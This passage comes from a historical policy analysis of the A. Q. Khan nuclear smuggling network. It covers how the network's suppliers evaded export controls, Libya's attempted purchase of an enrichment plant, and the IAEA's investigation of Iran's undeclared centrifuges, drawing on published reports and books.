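| South Africa | Tradefin Engineering | Equipment for feeding uranium gas into the centrifuges and removing it |

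Tahir, a Sri Lankan whose family ran a computer business in Dubai, met Khan while selling air conditioners to the Pakistani laboratory. Albright and Hinderstein call him the network's chief organiser and "money man". He told the Malaysian police that the network was loose and had no rigid hierarchy. This description suited him because it implied that he was not its deputy leader, but it agrees with other evidence. Breivik and Toft describe a web of friends, relatives and business partners, most of whom gathered in one place only once, at Tahir's wedding.

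The best-documented workshop is SCOPE, because Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published an account of it. The factory had about 30 permanent staff and also made vehicle parts. In 2001 Tahir offered it a contract worth about 13 million ringgit, supposedly for the oil and gas industry. Urs Tinner arrived as a consultant in April 2002 and installed machine tools, some bought through his father and his brother's company. The aluminium came from the Singapore subsidiary of a German firm. Between December 2002 and August 2003 the factory sent 14 types of component to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments.

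Staff noticed that Tinner took back each drawing when a part was finished and erased the technical drawings on the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and they believed him. He left in October 2003, the same month authorities in Italy seized a shipment of SCOPE's parts bound for Libya. He reportedly took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file with him.

The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what they were making. That conclusion deserves some caution because the account relies heavily on Tahir's own statements and, as the Taipei Times (2008) reported, the prime minister's son had a stake in SCOPE's parent company. Breivik and Toft say that American officials doubted the story. Still, most of the workforce plausibly knew nothing, because the parts were unremarkable and each person saw only a few. In South Africa, Johan Meyer of Tradefin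 admitted to prosecutors that he had known his equipment was for an enrichment plant. All three Tinners were sentenced in Switzerland in 2012, though the father's sentence was suspended.

The network could hide purchases of simple parts among ordinary industrial orders, but splitting up the work did less to help it make the most demanding parts. Tradefin tried and failed to make the steel rotors for the P-2, and Libya had received none under its large order when it gave up its programme in December 2003.

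### How the parts passed export controls

Export controls are national laws that require a company to get a licence before selling certain goods abroad. Since the 1970s, countries that sell nuclear technology have coordinated their lists of controlled goods through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary body. In most Western countries, the lists covered complete centrifuges and their major parts, but not the basic components a workshop could use to make them. The network ordered those components separately. It also chose items just below the technical limits on the lists, or quantities just too small to prompt a check.

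Many parts had plausible civilian uses. When the Malaysian police showed photographs of the seized components to the country's nuclear licensing board, its experts said that they "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components" and that identifying the assembly's purpose would have required seeing much more of it. A customs officer with one crate would have seen even less of the assembly, and in any case Malaysian law did not control such parts.

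The paperwork also concealed the destination. Exporters often have to name the final user of their goods, but workshops sent their products to Dubai under false end-user certificates, and traders there repackaged them for the real customer. In one case, SCOPE's delivery note gave the address of one Dubai company, but the consignment went to another on Urs Tinner's instructions. Dubai's free-trade zone applied few meaningful checks. Albright and Hinderstein found that most of the equipment in Libya had passed through the city, some of it more than once.

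Turkey and South Africa both belonged to the suppliers' group, but membership gave less protection than one might expect. It made some purchases easier, because other members sent them goods with almost no checks on the final use. Albright and Hinderstein call both governments' failure to stop the manufacture of centrifuge parts one of the most embarrassing aspects of the affair. Malaysia was outside the group and had capable factories, but its officials had little reason to think of it as a nuclear exporter.

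The designs made the controls on equipment less effective. Some of the machine tools that the network bought for Libya were not good enough to appear on the control lists. According to Albright and Hinderstein, they were adequate for making centrifuges because the network also supplied detailed manufacturing instructions for almost all the parts. A buyer without those instructions might have needed better machines, or at least many more attempts.

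Governments often failed to act on what they knew, so better lists would not have solved everything. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman and university friend of Khan's, sent Pakistan an average of one shipment a week during the 1990s and repeatedly ignored warnings from export officials. In 2005, a Dutch court sentenced him to four months in prison and a large fine. Prosecutors had to prove that a supplier knew what a part was for, and Corera notes that a supplier could always claim he thought he was working for an oil company. Corera thinks a sentence of a year or two did little to deter suppliers when a contract could bring in millions of dollars.

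### Designs on disc

Albright and Hinderstein considered the network's "virtual library" of centrifuge designs and manufacturing manuals the key to its success. The suppliers and workshops were replaceable. When Tahir dropped a plan to make components in Turkey, he moved the work and the drawings to Malaysia.

Corera reports that members of the network in Dubai began copying the designs onto CDs in 2002. Paper copies had already been hard to trace, since Khan's own had gone unexamined for years, but with discs a whole archive could be duplicated in a few minutes. The material included weapon designs as well as centrifuge designs. Libya handed over weapon design documents, and Breivik and Toft note that much of that information fitted on a single disc.

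Investigators could count steel tubes and centrifuge parts because each object was in only one place. If a supplier had delivered 200 centrifuges and the customer returned 200, every centrifuge was accounted for, provided nobody had copied them in the meantime. Returning a disc of designs doesn't give the same assurance, because its holder may have made any number of copies, and neither the disc nor the original file would necessarily show it. A recipient can also honestly hand over everything it has without knowing what the seller kept.

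The same problem remained when governments seized or destroyed the files they found. In 2008 the Swiss president announced that his government had shredded the Tinner case files, around 30,000 documents, to keep them from terrorists and unauthorised states. Critics suspected that the real purpose was to hide the family's dealings with the CIA. Shredding could remove only the copies in Swiss hands. Albright and Hinderstein wanted investigators to retrieve as much of the library as possible, and warned that what remained could become the core of a future network. Some members of the existing network had already had time to destroy records that might have shown who held copies. Corera reports that before the network collapsed, intelligence services overheard its businessmen discussing another customer. The services had not firmly identified that customer when he wrote.

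### Did Khan act alone?

In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and took full responsibility. The government maintained that he had sold nuclear technology for personal gain, without the knowledge of his civilian or military superiors. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him conditionally within a day and put him under house arrest. Pakistan has not prosecuted any of the laboratory staff it detained. It refused to let the IAEA question Khan directly, so the agency could only submit written questions through the government.

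There is evidence that Khan acted largely independently of the Pakistani government. He ran his laboratory with almost unlimited funds and could buy what he liked. He could use cargo aircraft, and customs officers did not inspect his imports or exports. He owned property far beyond what he could afford on his official salary, including a hotel in Mali. The sale to Libya relied heavily on private dealers, and much of the equipment never entered Pakistan, so officials there could have missed it. Corera concludes that Khan was mostly a lone actor.

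Several American officials tell a different story. Henry Rowen, then at the Pentagon, says that General Mirza Aslam Beg, Pakistan's army chief, told him in 1990 that Pakistan would share nuclear technology with Iran if American support proved inadequate. Robert Oakley, a former US ambassador, says that Beg described an understanding with Iran in 1991, under which Pakistan would help Iran's nuclear programme in return for oil and conventional weapons. Beg denies Rowen's account, but has admitted that Khan told him about a transfer of used centrifuges. He says Khan assured him that they were too outdated to help Iran much.

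The government had also officially announced that Pakistan could export nuclear equipment, according to Breivik and Toft. In 2000, staff from Khan's laboratory handed out brochures for nuclear technology at a state arms fair in Karachi and told visitors that the government had approved every item for export. Pakistani intelligence later called the brochures fakes. Musharraf argued that most of what Khan passed on was knowledge, which nobody could have detected in transit. This may be true of drawings, but large quantities of hardware also left the country, and the army guarded the nuclear programme. Breivik and Toft find it implausible that the government knew nothing.

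Accounts from inside Pakistan mostly shift the blame. Beg said that civilian leaders were responsible for controlling Khan. Benazir Bhutto, prime minister for part of the period, said that she had forbidden nuclear exports and that the army must have known. Beg had in fact refused her access to the laboratory. Khan claimed sole responsibility in public but reportedly told investigators that army officers had approved transfers.

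The evidence of Pakistani government involvement varies by customer. It is strongest for North Korea, where Khan went for missiles that Pakistan wanted, and where Albright and Hinderstein think official knowledge or approval most likely. Beg admitted knowing of at least one transfer to Iran. The evidence of a government decision to supply Libya is weaker, though some centrifuges and uranium apparently went there by air directly from Pakistan. Corera's explanation is consistent with all of this. He thinks officials may have told Khan to do whatever it took to get a missile, without ordering him to trade centrifuges for it.

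Since the NPT did not bind Pakistan, whether the laboratory director acted on his own or with the government's approval matters mainly for prevention. Tighter security and honest customs checks might have stopped a corrupt director, but not a government that wanted the goods to leave.

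## Libya's purchased enrichment plant

Libya, the Khan network's most ambitious customer, tried to buy a whole enrichment plant while inspectors were checking little more than a research reactor. The main record of its purchases is a series of reports by the IAEA's director general, including *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) and a final report under the same title (2008). The reports rely largely on what Libya disclosed after it gave up the programme in December 2003, though inspectors compared much of this with the equipment, shipping papers and interviews with members of the network.

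### What safeguards covered in Libya

Libya's comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in July 1980. Like the standard text, it applies safeguards to nuclear material "for the exclusive purpose of verifying that such material is not diverted" to weapons. Libya's declared programme then consisted of a Soviet-supplied research reactor and a tiny experimental one, both at the Tajura research centre near Tripoli.

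Libya also bought 2,263 tonnes of yellowcake, the concentrate that mills produce from uranium ore, from Niger between 1978 and 1981. This yellowcake contained 1,587 tonnes of uranium. Libya reported the 1,000 tonnes of uranium that arrived after the agreement took effect, and had no duty to report the rest. Centrifuges can't use yellowcake until a chemical plant has purified it and converted it into uranium hexafluoride, which they spin as a gas.

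Libya's first violations were small, and some took place at the site under safeguards. Between 1983 and 1989, scientists at Tajura converted small batches of yellowcake into other uranium compounds and metal without telling the IAEA. These experiments used less than 40 kg of yellowcake, a tiny fraction of a significant quantity. The scientists also irradiated several dozen uranium samples, each weighing a few grams, in the declared reactor and separated plutonium from two of them.

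Libya was open about its general interest in nuclear technology. In 1982 it asked the IAEA's technical cooperation department for help producing uranium fluorides, a group that includes uranium hexafluoride. The request had a plausible peaceful explanation, because Libya was then trying to buy nuclear power stations from several countries. The IAEA did not provide that help, but it ran a small training project in fluorine chemistry for Libya in 1985.

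### Buying the plant

Libya first tried to develop its own centrifuge. A foreign expert worked with its technicians from the early 1980s until 1992, but by Libya's account they never got a machine to work. In January 1984, Khan offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology. A senior Libyan official thought the country lacked the people and industry for it, and Libya declined the offer. Libya made a deal with Khan's network in 1991 and received some P-1 designs and components, though officials felt they had overpaid. A United Nations embargo in 1992 halted the deal and left much of the equipment in storage in Dubai.

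Libya returned to the network in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200, but not the rotors or magnets for those 200. (The IAEA's reports on Libya call the P-1 and P-2 the L-1 and L-2.) Two P-2 centrifuges arrived in September 2000. Libya then ordered 5,000 more and later doubled the order to 10,000, along with the pumps, pipes, power supplies and gas-handling equipment to run them. It also bought a precision workshop to support the centrifuge programme. The network's earlier customers had mostly received second-hand Pakistani machines, according to *AQ Khan Redux?*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI.

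The plant would have needed uranium hexafluoride, so Libya tried to buy that too. It discussed a purchase of 20 tonnes with the network and received about 2 tonnes, in three cylinders, in 2000 and 2001. In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also supplied documents on the design and manufacture of a nuclear weapon.

Accounts of the price differ. *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* (Mishra, 2006) cites Libyan officials who put the combined price of the weapon blueprints and enrichment technology at more than $50 million. A son of Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, said Libya had spent at least $40 million on plans for a bomb. Both figures are well below the $200 million that the Office of Technology Assessment estimated for the cheapest open route to one bomb a year, though Libya never got a working plant.

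Most of these purchases fell outside what Libya had to report.

| Years | What Libya obtained | Duty to report it under the safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–81 | Yellowcake containing 1,587 tonnes of uranium | Yes for the 1,000 tonnes that arrived after July 1980, which Libya reported |
| From 1986 | A uranium conversion plant in modules, from a Japanese company | Yes, design information, which Libya did not give in time |
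| 1997 | 20 P-1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more | Not for the machines, but yes for the design of the pilot plant, which Libya did not give in time |
| 2000 | Two P-2 centrifuges | No |
| 2000–01 | About 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride | Yes, but Libya did not report it |
| 2001–02 | Documents on weapon design and manufacture | No |
| 2002–03 | Parts for the order of 10,000 P-2 centrifuges | Not for the parts |

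The IAEA's list of Libya's reporting failures also omits the centrifuge parts and the weapon documents, though it covers the secret uranium imports, the experiments at Tajura and the late design information. Yet Libya later confirmed that it had been seeking nuclear weapons since the mid-1980s, and on a plain reading, Article II of the NPT forbade it to accept such parts and documents.

Kerr (2019) notes in *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States* that since 1992 the IAEA's board has required governments to submit design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. This rule arguably required Libya to notify the agency when it ordered 10,000 centrifuges for the large plant, but the agency depended on Libya to do so.

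Even the hexafluoride was a small amount by the standards of material accountancy, since 2 tonnes contain roughly 1.35 tonnes of uranium, less than a seventh of a significant quantity. Libya could have declared it and asked the IAEA to exempt it from safeguards. In 2008, after almost five years of investigation, the IAEA still reported that it had verified the non-diversion of Libya's declared nuclear material, which is what safeguards were designed to test.

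### How the programme came to light

American and British intelligence services found Libya's purchases by watching the seller, the Khan network. The fullest official review is *Case Study: Libya*, by a US commission that compared earlier intelligence on Libya's weapons with what inspectors found. Until 1999, American analysts had regarded Libya as inept, with few scientists and little advanced industry. By 2000, intelligence from inside the Khan network showed that the network was shipping centrifuge technology to Libya. The services later learned that it had also supplied Libya's weapon design. The commission kept the details of these operations secret, but according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*, the CIA had penetrated the Malaysian company that made the centrifuge parts.

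The talks that ended the programme began separately, with an approach from Libya. In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told British intelligence that they wanted to "clear the air" about unconventional weapons. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017), published in a CIA journal, reconstructs the talks from memoirs and interviews with former officials, several of whom had negotiated with the Libyans. The account is therefore well informed, but it mostly reflects American and British perspectives.

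President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair agreed to test the offer through their intelligence services. Steve Kappes of the CIA and a British colleague met the Libyans in April, May and August. Kusa admitted in general terms that Libya had broken arms control treaties, but he wanted concessions first and would not agree to verification. In September Gaddafi told Kappes that he wanted to "clean the file". He objected to inspections but thought "visits" by experts might be acceptable.

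Meanwhile Libya was still importing centrifuge parts. That autumn, intelligence officers learned that the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship, was carrying some of them from Dubai. The ship put in at the Italian port of Taranto in early October 2003, with German and Italian consent. Officials removed five 40-foot containers holding thousands of components, listed in the ship's papers as "used machine parts". According to Mishra, the boxes had the logo of SCOPE, the Malaysian factory, on them. Kappes credited the new Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led arrangement for intercepting such cargoes, with getting the ship into port.

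On 7 October, a British officer told the Libyans about the seizure. They replied that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks started. They also agreed to a visit by American and British experts later that month, but still withheld information, especially on nuclear matters. Kappes and his colleague confronted them with more evidence in late November, and during a second visit in December the Libyans admitted to the weapons programme, the hexafluoride and the weapon design documents. On 19 December, after further bargaining over the wording, Libya announced publicly that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

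It is unclear how much the seizure influenced that decision. The commission called it a critical factor, but Libya had made its first approach more than six months earlier. Kappes thought the Libyans wanted foreign investment in their oil industry and education in the West, and were impressed by the speed of the American campaign in Afghanistan. The commission suggested that slow progress on the bomb may also have contributed. The seizure seems to have mattered most for how much Libya disclosed, because its negotiators had made only general statements until October.

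### Checking what Libya gave up

Libya briefed the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, the day after the announcement. On 29 December it gave inspectors a four-page summary of more than twenty years of undeclared work and promised to act as though the Additional Protocol were already in force. American and British teams removed the centrifuges and related equipment to the United States between January and March 2004, while IAEA inspectors observed and sealed some items. ElBaradei (2004) sent the Security Council the resolution in which the IAEA's board found Libya in non-compliance. The board asked him to report the finding "for information purposes only" because Libya was cooperating.

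Accountancy worked well on the yellowcake. Workers spent months rearranging the drums so that inspectors could reach them. The inspectors counted all 6,367 drums, tested 160 randomly chosen ones for natural uranium, and weighed and sampled another 23. The IAEA's August 2004 report confirmed the number of drums, and laboratory results later confirmed their contents.

Some of the centrifuges carried traces of highly enriched uranium, which could have meant that Libya had secretly run an enrichment plant. Libya said the contamination had come with the imported equipment, and inspectors needed the supplier's cooperation to check this. They compared the traces with samples from centrifuge components that Pakistan sent them in 2005, and the findings supported Libya's claim.

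Inspectors also depended on people outside Libya for the history of the purchases. Libya's first summary omitted its dealings with Khan before 1995. The IAEA learned of them only in early 2007, from members of the network. Libya then supplied details of the 1984 and 1991 contacts.

The weapon documents were even harder to check. Libya said that it had handed over everything it had received on weapon design, and that it had never had any of it in electronic form. The IAEA wrote that it was "practically impossible" to prove or disprove such statements. Libya also claimed that it had not assessed the documents, which surprised inspectors because it was spending so much on enrichment. Inspectors visited universities, workshops and missile factories and found no sign of weapons work.

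In its final report, the IAEA called Libya's account of the P-2 order "consistent" with its findings, meaning that the evidence supported it. It called Libya's claim to have done no work with the weapon documents only "not inconsistent", meaning that it had too little information to confirm the claim but nothing credible against it. Reuters reported in 2008 that inspectors still could not guarantee that Libya had no undeclared material or activities. According to Kerr, the agency has since concluded that all of Libya's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

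### How close Libya came

Libya was years from a weapon, and perhaps further than its orders suggested. By October 2000 it had successfully run a single P-1 centrifuge, and it began installing three small cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. The total of 92 was more than four times the number of complete machines it had received. In April 2002 it moved the equipment for security reasons before finishing any of the cascades.

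The larger P-2 order had produced a store full of parts, which inspectors found still in unopened boxes in January 2004. The network had failed to make the rotors, and no other rotating parts had arrived either. The supporting equipment for the 10,000 machines was still in another African country, where Libyan engineers had gone to study it.

Libya also had no means of making hexafluoride. It had ordered that capability with its conversion plant, but the supplier never delivered it, and the rest of the plant arrived without instructions for assembly or operation. The 2 tonnes of hexafluoride that Libya did import contained between 9 and 10 kg of uranium-235. Even an enrichment plant that extracted all of it would have produced less than half the significant quantity of 25 kg. The 20 tonnes that Libya had wanted would have contained about 95 kg.

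The network had arranged training for Libyans in welding, power systems, gas handling and computer-controlled machining at several places abroad. Libya said the training never included practical work on assembling or running centrifuges. Pakistan had needed years of such work at Kahuta, even with more experienced staff. The IAEA concluded that Libya could neither design nor make the components of a nuclear weapon.

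American intelligence had overestimated the programme. In 1999 analysts thought Libya could have a weapon by 2015, and in 2001, after new evidence of its purchases, they brought the date forward to 2007. A later intelligence estimate called the 2007 date unrealistic. According to the commission, the analysts knew fairly accurately what Libya had bought, but often equated buying equipment with being able to use it. They had far more information about purchases than about Libya's engineers and industry, which may have led them to give the purchases too much weight.

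Libya's slow progress is good evidence that a state cannot simply buy a nuclear capability, but weaker evidence that the purchases were harmless. The missing rotors and feed material were on order, and Libya might have got some of the plant working with several more years and a different rotor supplier. ElBaradei guessed at the time that Libya was three to seven years from a weapon.

### Whether the services waited too long

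The United States knew by 2000 that centrifuge technology was going to Libya, but did not stop a shipment until October 2003. The journalists Collins and Frantz argue in *Fallout* that the CIA ignored Khan's trade for more than a quarter of a century, then did too little, too late. Mishra makes a similar complaint about the American response.

George Tenet, who ran the CIA from 1997 to 2004, defended the wait in his memoirs, which Tobey quotes. Early intelligence on Khan was fragmentary. If the agency had acted on the first good lead, it might have stopped one shipment, but the rest of the network would have known to hide and could have rebuilt. By waiting, the CIA and its British partners identified the network's scientists, front companies, finances and factories on three continents. Waiting also gave them drawings taken from Khan himself, which Tenet showed to President Musharraf of Pakistan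 in a New York hotel in September 2003.

Events support part of this defence. The network kept going after Khan lost his post at the laboratory, so removing one man was not enough to stop it. The evidence gathered over those years also helped get the admissions from Libya. Albright and Hinderstein write that the seizure and Libya's renunciation led to further discoveries and the arrest of many of the network's main figures, including Khan.

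Tobey's claim that the CIA watched Khan so closely that he "could pose little danger" is harder to accept. The weapon documents, most of the hexafluoride and large quantities of P-2 parts reached Libya after 2000. The published record does not show when the services learned of the weapon documents, so it is unclear whether they could have stopped that transfer. Even in the operation against the BBC China, officials at Taranto missed one container of P-2 parts, which reached Libya in March 2004. The IAEA learned of it only because the Libyans reported it.

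The gamble mostly succeeded with the hardware. Libya never got the P-2 parts to work, and the United States eventually removed them. The documents were a greater risk, because copies could survive anywhere in the network. The IAEA later found that some members of the network still had documents on making and testing weapon components, including material more up to date than a related document found in Iran.

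## Iran's undeclared centrifuges

Iran was the Khan network's first known foreign customer. Unlike Libya, it learned to build and run the machines it had bought, and it did much of this close to sites that inspectors visited regularly. Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement had been in force since May 1974. According to the UK Foreign Office's *Iran Nuclear*, a 2005 document collection, IAEA reports describe nuclear activities going back as much as 18 years, many of which Iran had long failed to declare. The fullest early account is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), which compiles the agency's findings since September 2002.

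### What the network offered and delivered

Iran says it began working on centrifuges in 1985 by searching published technical literature. In 1987 a foreign intermediary offered it drawings, parts and materials for a plant of 2,000 centrifuges, and equipment for making and casting uranium metal. The only surviving record of the offer is one handwritten page, which Iran showed inspectors in January 2005 and gave them a copy of in October 2007. The IAEA reported in November 2007 that it believed the page dated from 1987 but had still not identified the author.

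Iran said it accepted only a small part of the offer, namely some components of two disassembled P-1 centrifuges, with drawings and specifications. It told the IAEA that the president of its atomic energy organisation had decided to acquire the technology, with the prime minister's endorsement.

Iran bought more centrifuge parts in the mid-1990s. A former official of the atomic energy organisation described two shipments, in March 1994 and July 1996, with parts for 500 P-1 centrifuges. Iran also received a second set of P-1 drawings, apparently a duplicate of the first. In 1997 the network replaced some components because they were of poor quality. Iran counted 13 official meetings with the network between 1994 and 1999.

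The drawings for the more advanced P-2 centrifuge arrived in the same period, but Iran left them out of an October 2003 letter that it described as a full picture of its nuclear activities. In January 2004, after further questions from the IAEA, Iran admitted having them. It first said they had arrived in 1994, then changed the date to about 1995. It also said it had meant to declare the P-2 work later, under the Additional Protocol. In 2004 Nuclear Engineering International reported that Iran said it had received only general drawings, without manufacturing details or components.

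Iran also said it did nothing with the P-2 drawings until 2002, because it was short of specialists and still having trouble with the P-1. A private contractor in Tehran then made seven rotors to a modified design. The IAEA doubted the seven-year gap, partly because the contractor had adapted the design so soon after he said he first saw it. The contractor had asked a European dealer about 4,000 magnets suitable for P-2 centrifuges, enough for 2,000 machines. He said he had hinted at larger orders to get a better price. Iran said that the dealer delivered no magnets, but that Iran bought suitable ones from other suppliers in 2002.

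Late in 2005 inspectors learned of another item from the network, a 15-page document on producing and casting uranium metal, which is relevant to making weapon components. Iran said it had never asked for the document and had not acquired the related equipment. Pakistan later confirmed to the IAEA that it had an identical document. In its December 2015 final assessment of Iran's past work, the agency reported no sign of activities that it could trace directly to the document. It concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, but that the effort had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies.

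### What Iran had to report, year by year

As in Libya, buying drawings and parts created no duty to report. The original rule required states to submit design information for a new nuclear facility "normally not later than 180 days" before the facility was due to receive nuclear material. A 1992 rule moved the deadline to the decision to build, but it applied only to states that agreed to it, and Iran did not do so until February 2003.

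| Years | What Iran did | Duty to report it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Bought P-1 drawings and sample components | No |
| 1988–95 | Tested centrifuges at the Tehran Nuclear Research Centre, by its account without uranium | No |
| 1991 | Imported 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in three chemical forms | Yes, but Iran acknowledged it only in February 2003 |
| 1994–96 | Received parts for 500 P-1 centrifuges and drawings for the P-2 | No |
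| 1999 and 2002 | Fed uranium hexafluoride into centrifuges at a workshop in Tehran | Yes, both the uranium and the workshop, but Iran admitted the tests only in October 2003 |
| 2001 | Began building two enrichment plants at Natanz | Not yet, under the original rule |
| From February 2003 | Accepted the newer rule | Yes, from the decision to build |

The workshop belonged to the Kalaye Electric Company, a subsidiary of the atomic energy organisation. Iran had moved its centrifuge work there from the research centre in 1995.

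Natanz was a far larger project, with a planned pilot plant of about 1,000 centrifuges and a main plant of more than 50,000. Iran first put uranium gas into a centrifuge at the pilot plant on 25 June 2003. Counting back 180 days gives a deadline of 27 December 2002, which means Iran acknowledged the pilot plant about two months late. But the 180-day rule referred to the planned date and included the word "normally", so even this small breach is debatable. The IAEA's list of Iran's reporting failures includes Kalaye and the secret uranium, but not the construction of Natanz.

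Some secret work used facilities that were under safeguards. In unreported experiments between 1988 and 1993, Iranian scientists irradiated uranium in the research centre's reactor, which had been operating since the late 1960s, and separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium nearby. The uranium came from a stock that the IAEA had exempted from safeguards in 1978. In 1998, Iran declared that some depleted uranium had been lost in processing, although its scientists had used it in secret conversion experiments.

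In November 2004, after almost two years of such discoveries, the agency reported that it had accounted for all of Iran's declared nuclear material but could not yet rule out undeclared material or activities. It also said that it had limited legal authority to investigate possible weapons work without a link to nuclear material.

### How Natanz became known

On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The group described Natanz as a fuel production site. That December outside analysts used satellite images to argue publicly that it was a centrifuge plant.

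American intelligence was reportedly watching the site before the announcement, and some specialists suspect that a government gave the group its information. The group has never fully documented its sources. The public evidence therefore shows only that the announcement brought Natanz to public attention, not who first found it. Routine inspections did not find the site. The IAEA says that open-source reports prompted the questions it began asking Iran in August 2002.

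Iran acknowledged its centrifuge programme when ElBaradei visited on 20 and 21 February 2003, according to the IAEA's November 2003 report. It said the work had begun only in 1997 and relied on published information, computer modelling and tests without uranium. After inspecting the equipment and talking to Iranian officials, the IAEA's centrifuge experts concluded that nobody could have reached the level of development seen at Natanz by those means alone. In August 2003, Iran admitted that it had received centrifuge drawings from abroad around 1987.

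Inspectors could see that Iran must have had help because its centrifuges were too good for the history it had given. They could judge this from the engineering alone, without any nuclear material, but only after seeing the centrifuges in person, some 16 years after the first purchase.

### Particles on the equipment

The strongest physical evidence came from environmental sampling. Handling uranium releases particles too small to see, which settle on machines, walls and floors. Inspectors wipe these surfaces with clean cotton cloths. Laboratories then search the cloths for uranium and measure the isotopes in single particles with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass. The isotopes can show how enriched the uranium was, even after the material has been removed. The IAEA adopted the method in the 1990s, after it had proved useful to inspectors in Iraq.

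Iran tried to obstruct the inspection of the Kalaye workshop. It refused inspectors access in February 2003 and refused to let them take samples in March. It then dismantled the equipment, moved it to another company and renovated part of the building. The IAEA reported that this hampered its investigation. Inspectors still took samples in August, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran’s Nuclear Disclosure*, these showed highly enriched uranium.

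Iran said the particles had come with imported centrifuge parts and that it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 percent in a centrifuge. Iran might instead have enriched uranium in secret or imported enriched uranium without declaring it, either of which would have been much more serious. By November 2004 the IAEA had taken about 300 samples at workshops, stores and laboratories to find out which explanation was right.

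Several results supported Iran's account. Parts made in Iran carried mainly low-enriched particles, while imported parts carried highly enriched ones as well. Imported components, and rotors that Iranian technicians had assembled from them, carried particles of about 54 percent uranium-235. A sample taken from the pilot plant at Natanz before it began operating also contained such particles. Samples from Kalaye and from some stored imported components included particles enriched to as much as 70 percent, but almost no depleted uranium. Enrichment always leaves depleted uranium behind, so its near absence was evidence that Iran had not enriched the material there.

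Many particles also contained unusually large amounts of uranium-236, an isotope that forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron in a reactor. This suggested that whoever enriched the uranium had started with material recovered from used reactor fuel. Samples from a possible country of origin also contained elevated uranium-236, but at different levels.

Uranium particles enriched to about 36 percent were harder to explain. Inspectors found them mostly in one room at Kalaye and on balancing machines that had once stood in the workshop. If imported parts had carried the particles in, inspectors might have expected to find them wherever those parts had gone. According to Dawn's *Iran not cleared yet* (2004), diplomats close to the IAEA thought the pattern of contamination could point to attempts to enrich uranium to bomb-grade levels.

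To test Iran's explanation, the IAEA needed comparison samples from the supplier. In February 2004 diplomats told the Los Angeles Times that Pakistan was refusing to provide samples of its weapons-grade uranium. By June, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported, the agency had determined that the components came from Pakistan and that much of the contamination appeared to match uranium enriched there. Pakistan then shared some of its analyses. In 2005 it sent centrifuge components to Vienna, and the agency also used them in its Libyan investigation. The results supported a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched particles but did not settle the source of all the low-enriched ones.

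The purchased parts could be traced only because they were second-hand and had picked up particles of Pakistani uranium, which neither the buyer nor the seller had managed to remove. New parts from a factory like SCOPE in Malaysia would have had no such particles. The drawings had none either, since Iran showed them to inspectors as electronic copies. The IAEA could link contaminated metal to a country within about a year, but after almost three years it could not say who had written the 1987 offer.

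Sampling also came late, because inspectors did not know where to take samples until the opposition group's announcement and Iran's first admissions led them to the equipment.

### What the purchases saved Iran

Iran got its first P-1 centrifuge drawings in 1987 and first tested a centrifuge with uranium gas 12 years later, in 1999. In 2002 it fed gas into as many as 19 machines. By October 2003 it had almost finished installing a cascade of 164 centrifuges at the pilot plant, but it shut the cascade down the next month as part of a suspension agreed with European governments. In April 2006 it announced that a 164-machine cascade had enriched uranium to about 3.5 percent.

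Iran thus took 19 years to get from first drawings to a working cascade, or about 17 without the suspension. Pakistan took roughly nine years from Khan's departure from the Netherlands to full operation at Kahuta, a much larger plant. Iran had some of the same designs as Khan, but not his experience or contacts, and some of the components it bought were faulty.

The purchases still saved Iran the work of inventing a centrifuge, and in the mid-1990s it could buy parts that it could not yet make well. If the IAEA's experts were right, Iran could not have reached the level it had reached at Natanz in 2003 without this help. Nobody can say how many more years it would have needed on its own.

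Iran's experience with the P-2 shows how much work remains after a country obtains a centrifuge design. The contractor decided that Iran could not make the steel rotor in the drawings, so he substituted a shorter one of carbon composite. According to Iran, even that rotor never got beyond mechanical tests.

Iran also bought equipment to enrich uranium with lasers, signing contracts with four foreign suppliers between 1975 and 1998. Some of the equipment never worked properly, and some never arrived. One laboratory ran fairly well until its foreign scientists left in 1994, but technical problems then prevented further success, and it collected only milligrams of enriched uranium. IAEA experts thought the complete system from the last supplier could have produced highly enriched uranium, but the supplier could not get export licences for part of the order. Export controls worked in this case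 because Iran still needed particular machines from a particular supplier.

They did less to stop Iran from building a plant at Isfahan to convert yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride. Iran had ordered the complete plant from a foreign supplier. The contract was cancelled in 1997, which kept the supplier's equipment out of Iran, but Iran already had the engineering designs and built the plant itself. It gave the IAEA preliminary design information in July 2000 and began testing the plant in March 2004.

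### What inspectors know now

Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67 percent and let the IAEA monitor the manufacture of centrifuge parts, which gave inspectors much better information about its centrifuges than ordinary safeguards could provide. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving inspectors access to its centrifuge workshops, and in June 2022 it removed the agency's monitoring equipment. The IAEA (2025) said it had lost continuity of knowledge (an unbroken record of what exists and where it is) about centrifuge production and stocks and would be unable to restore it.

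Inspectors could still count centrifuges in the declared enrichment plants. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that about 22,000 were installed before June 2025, including some 14,700 advanced models, Iran International reported. This figure could not include any machines Iran had made and stored elsewhere.

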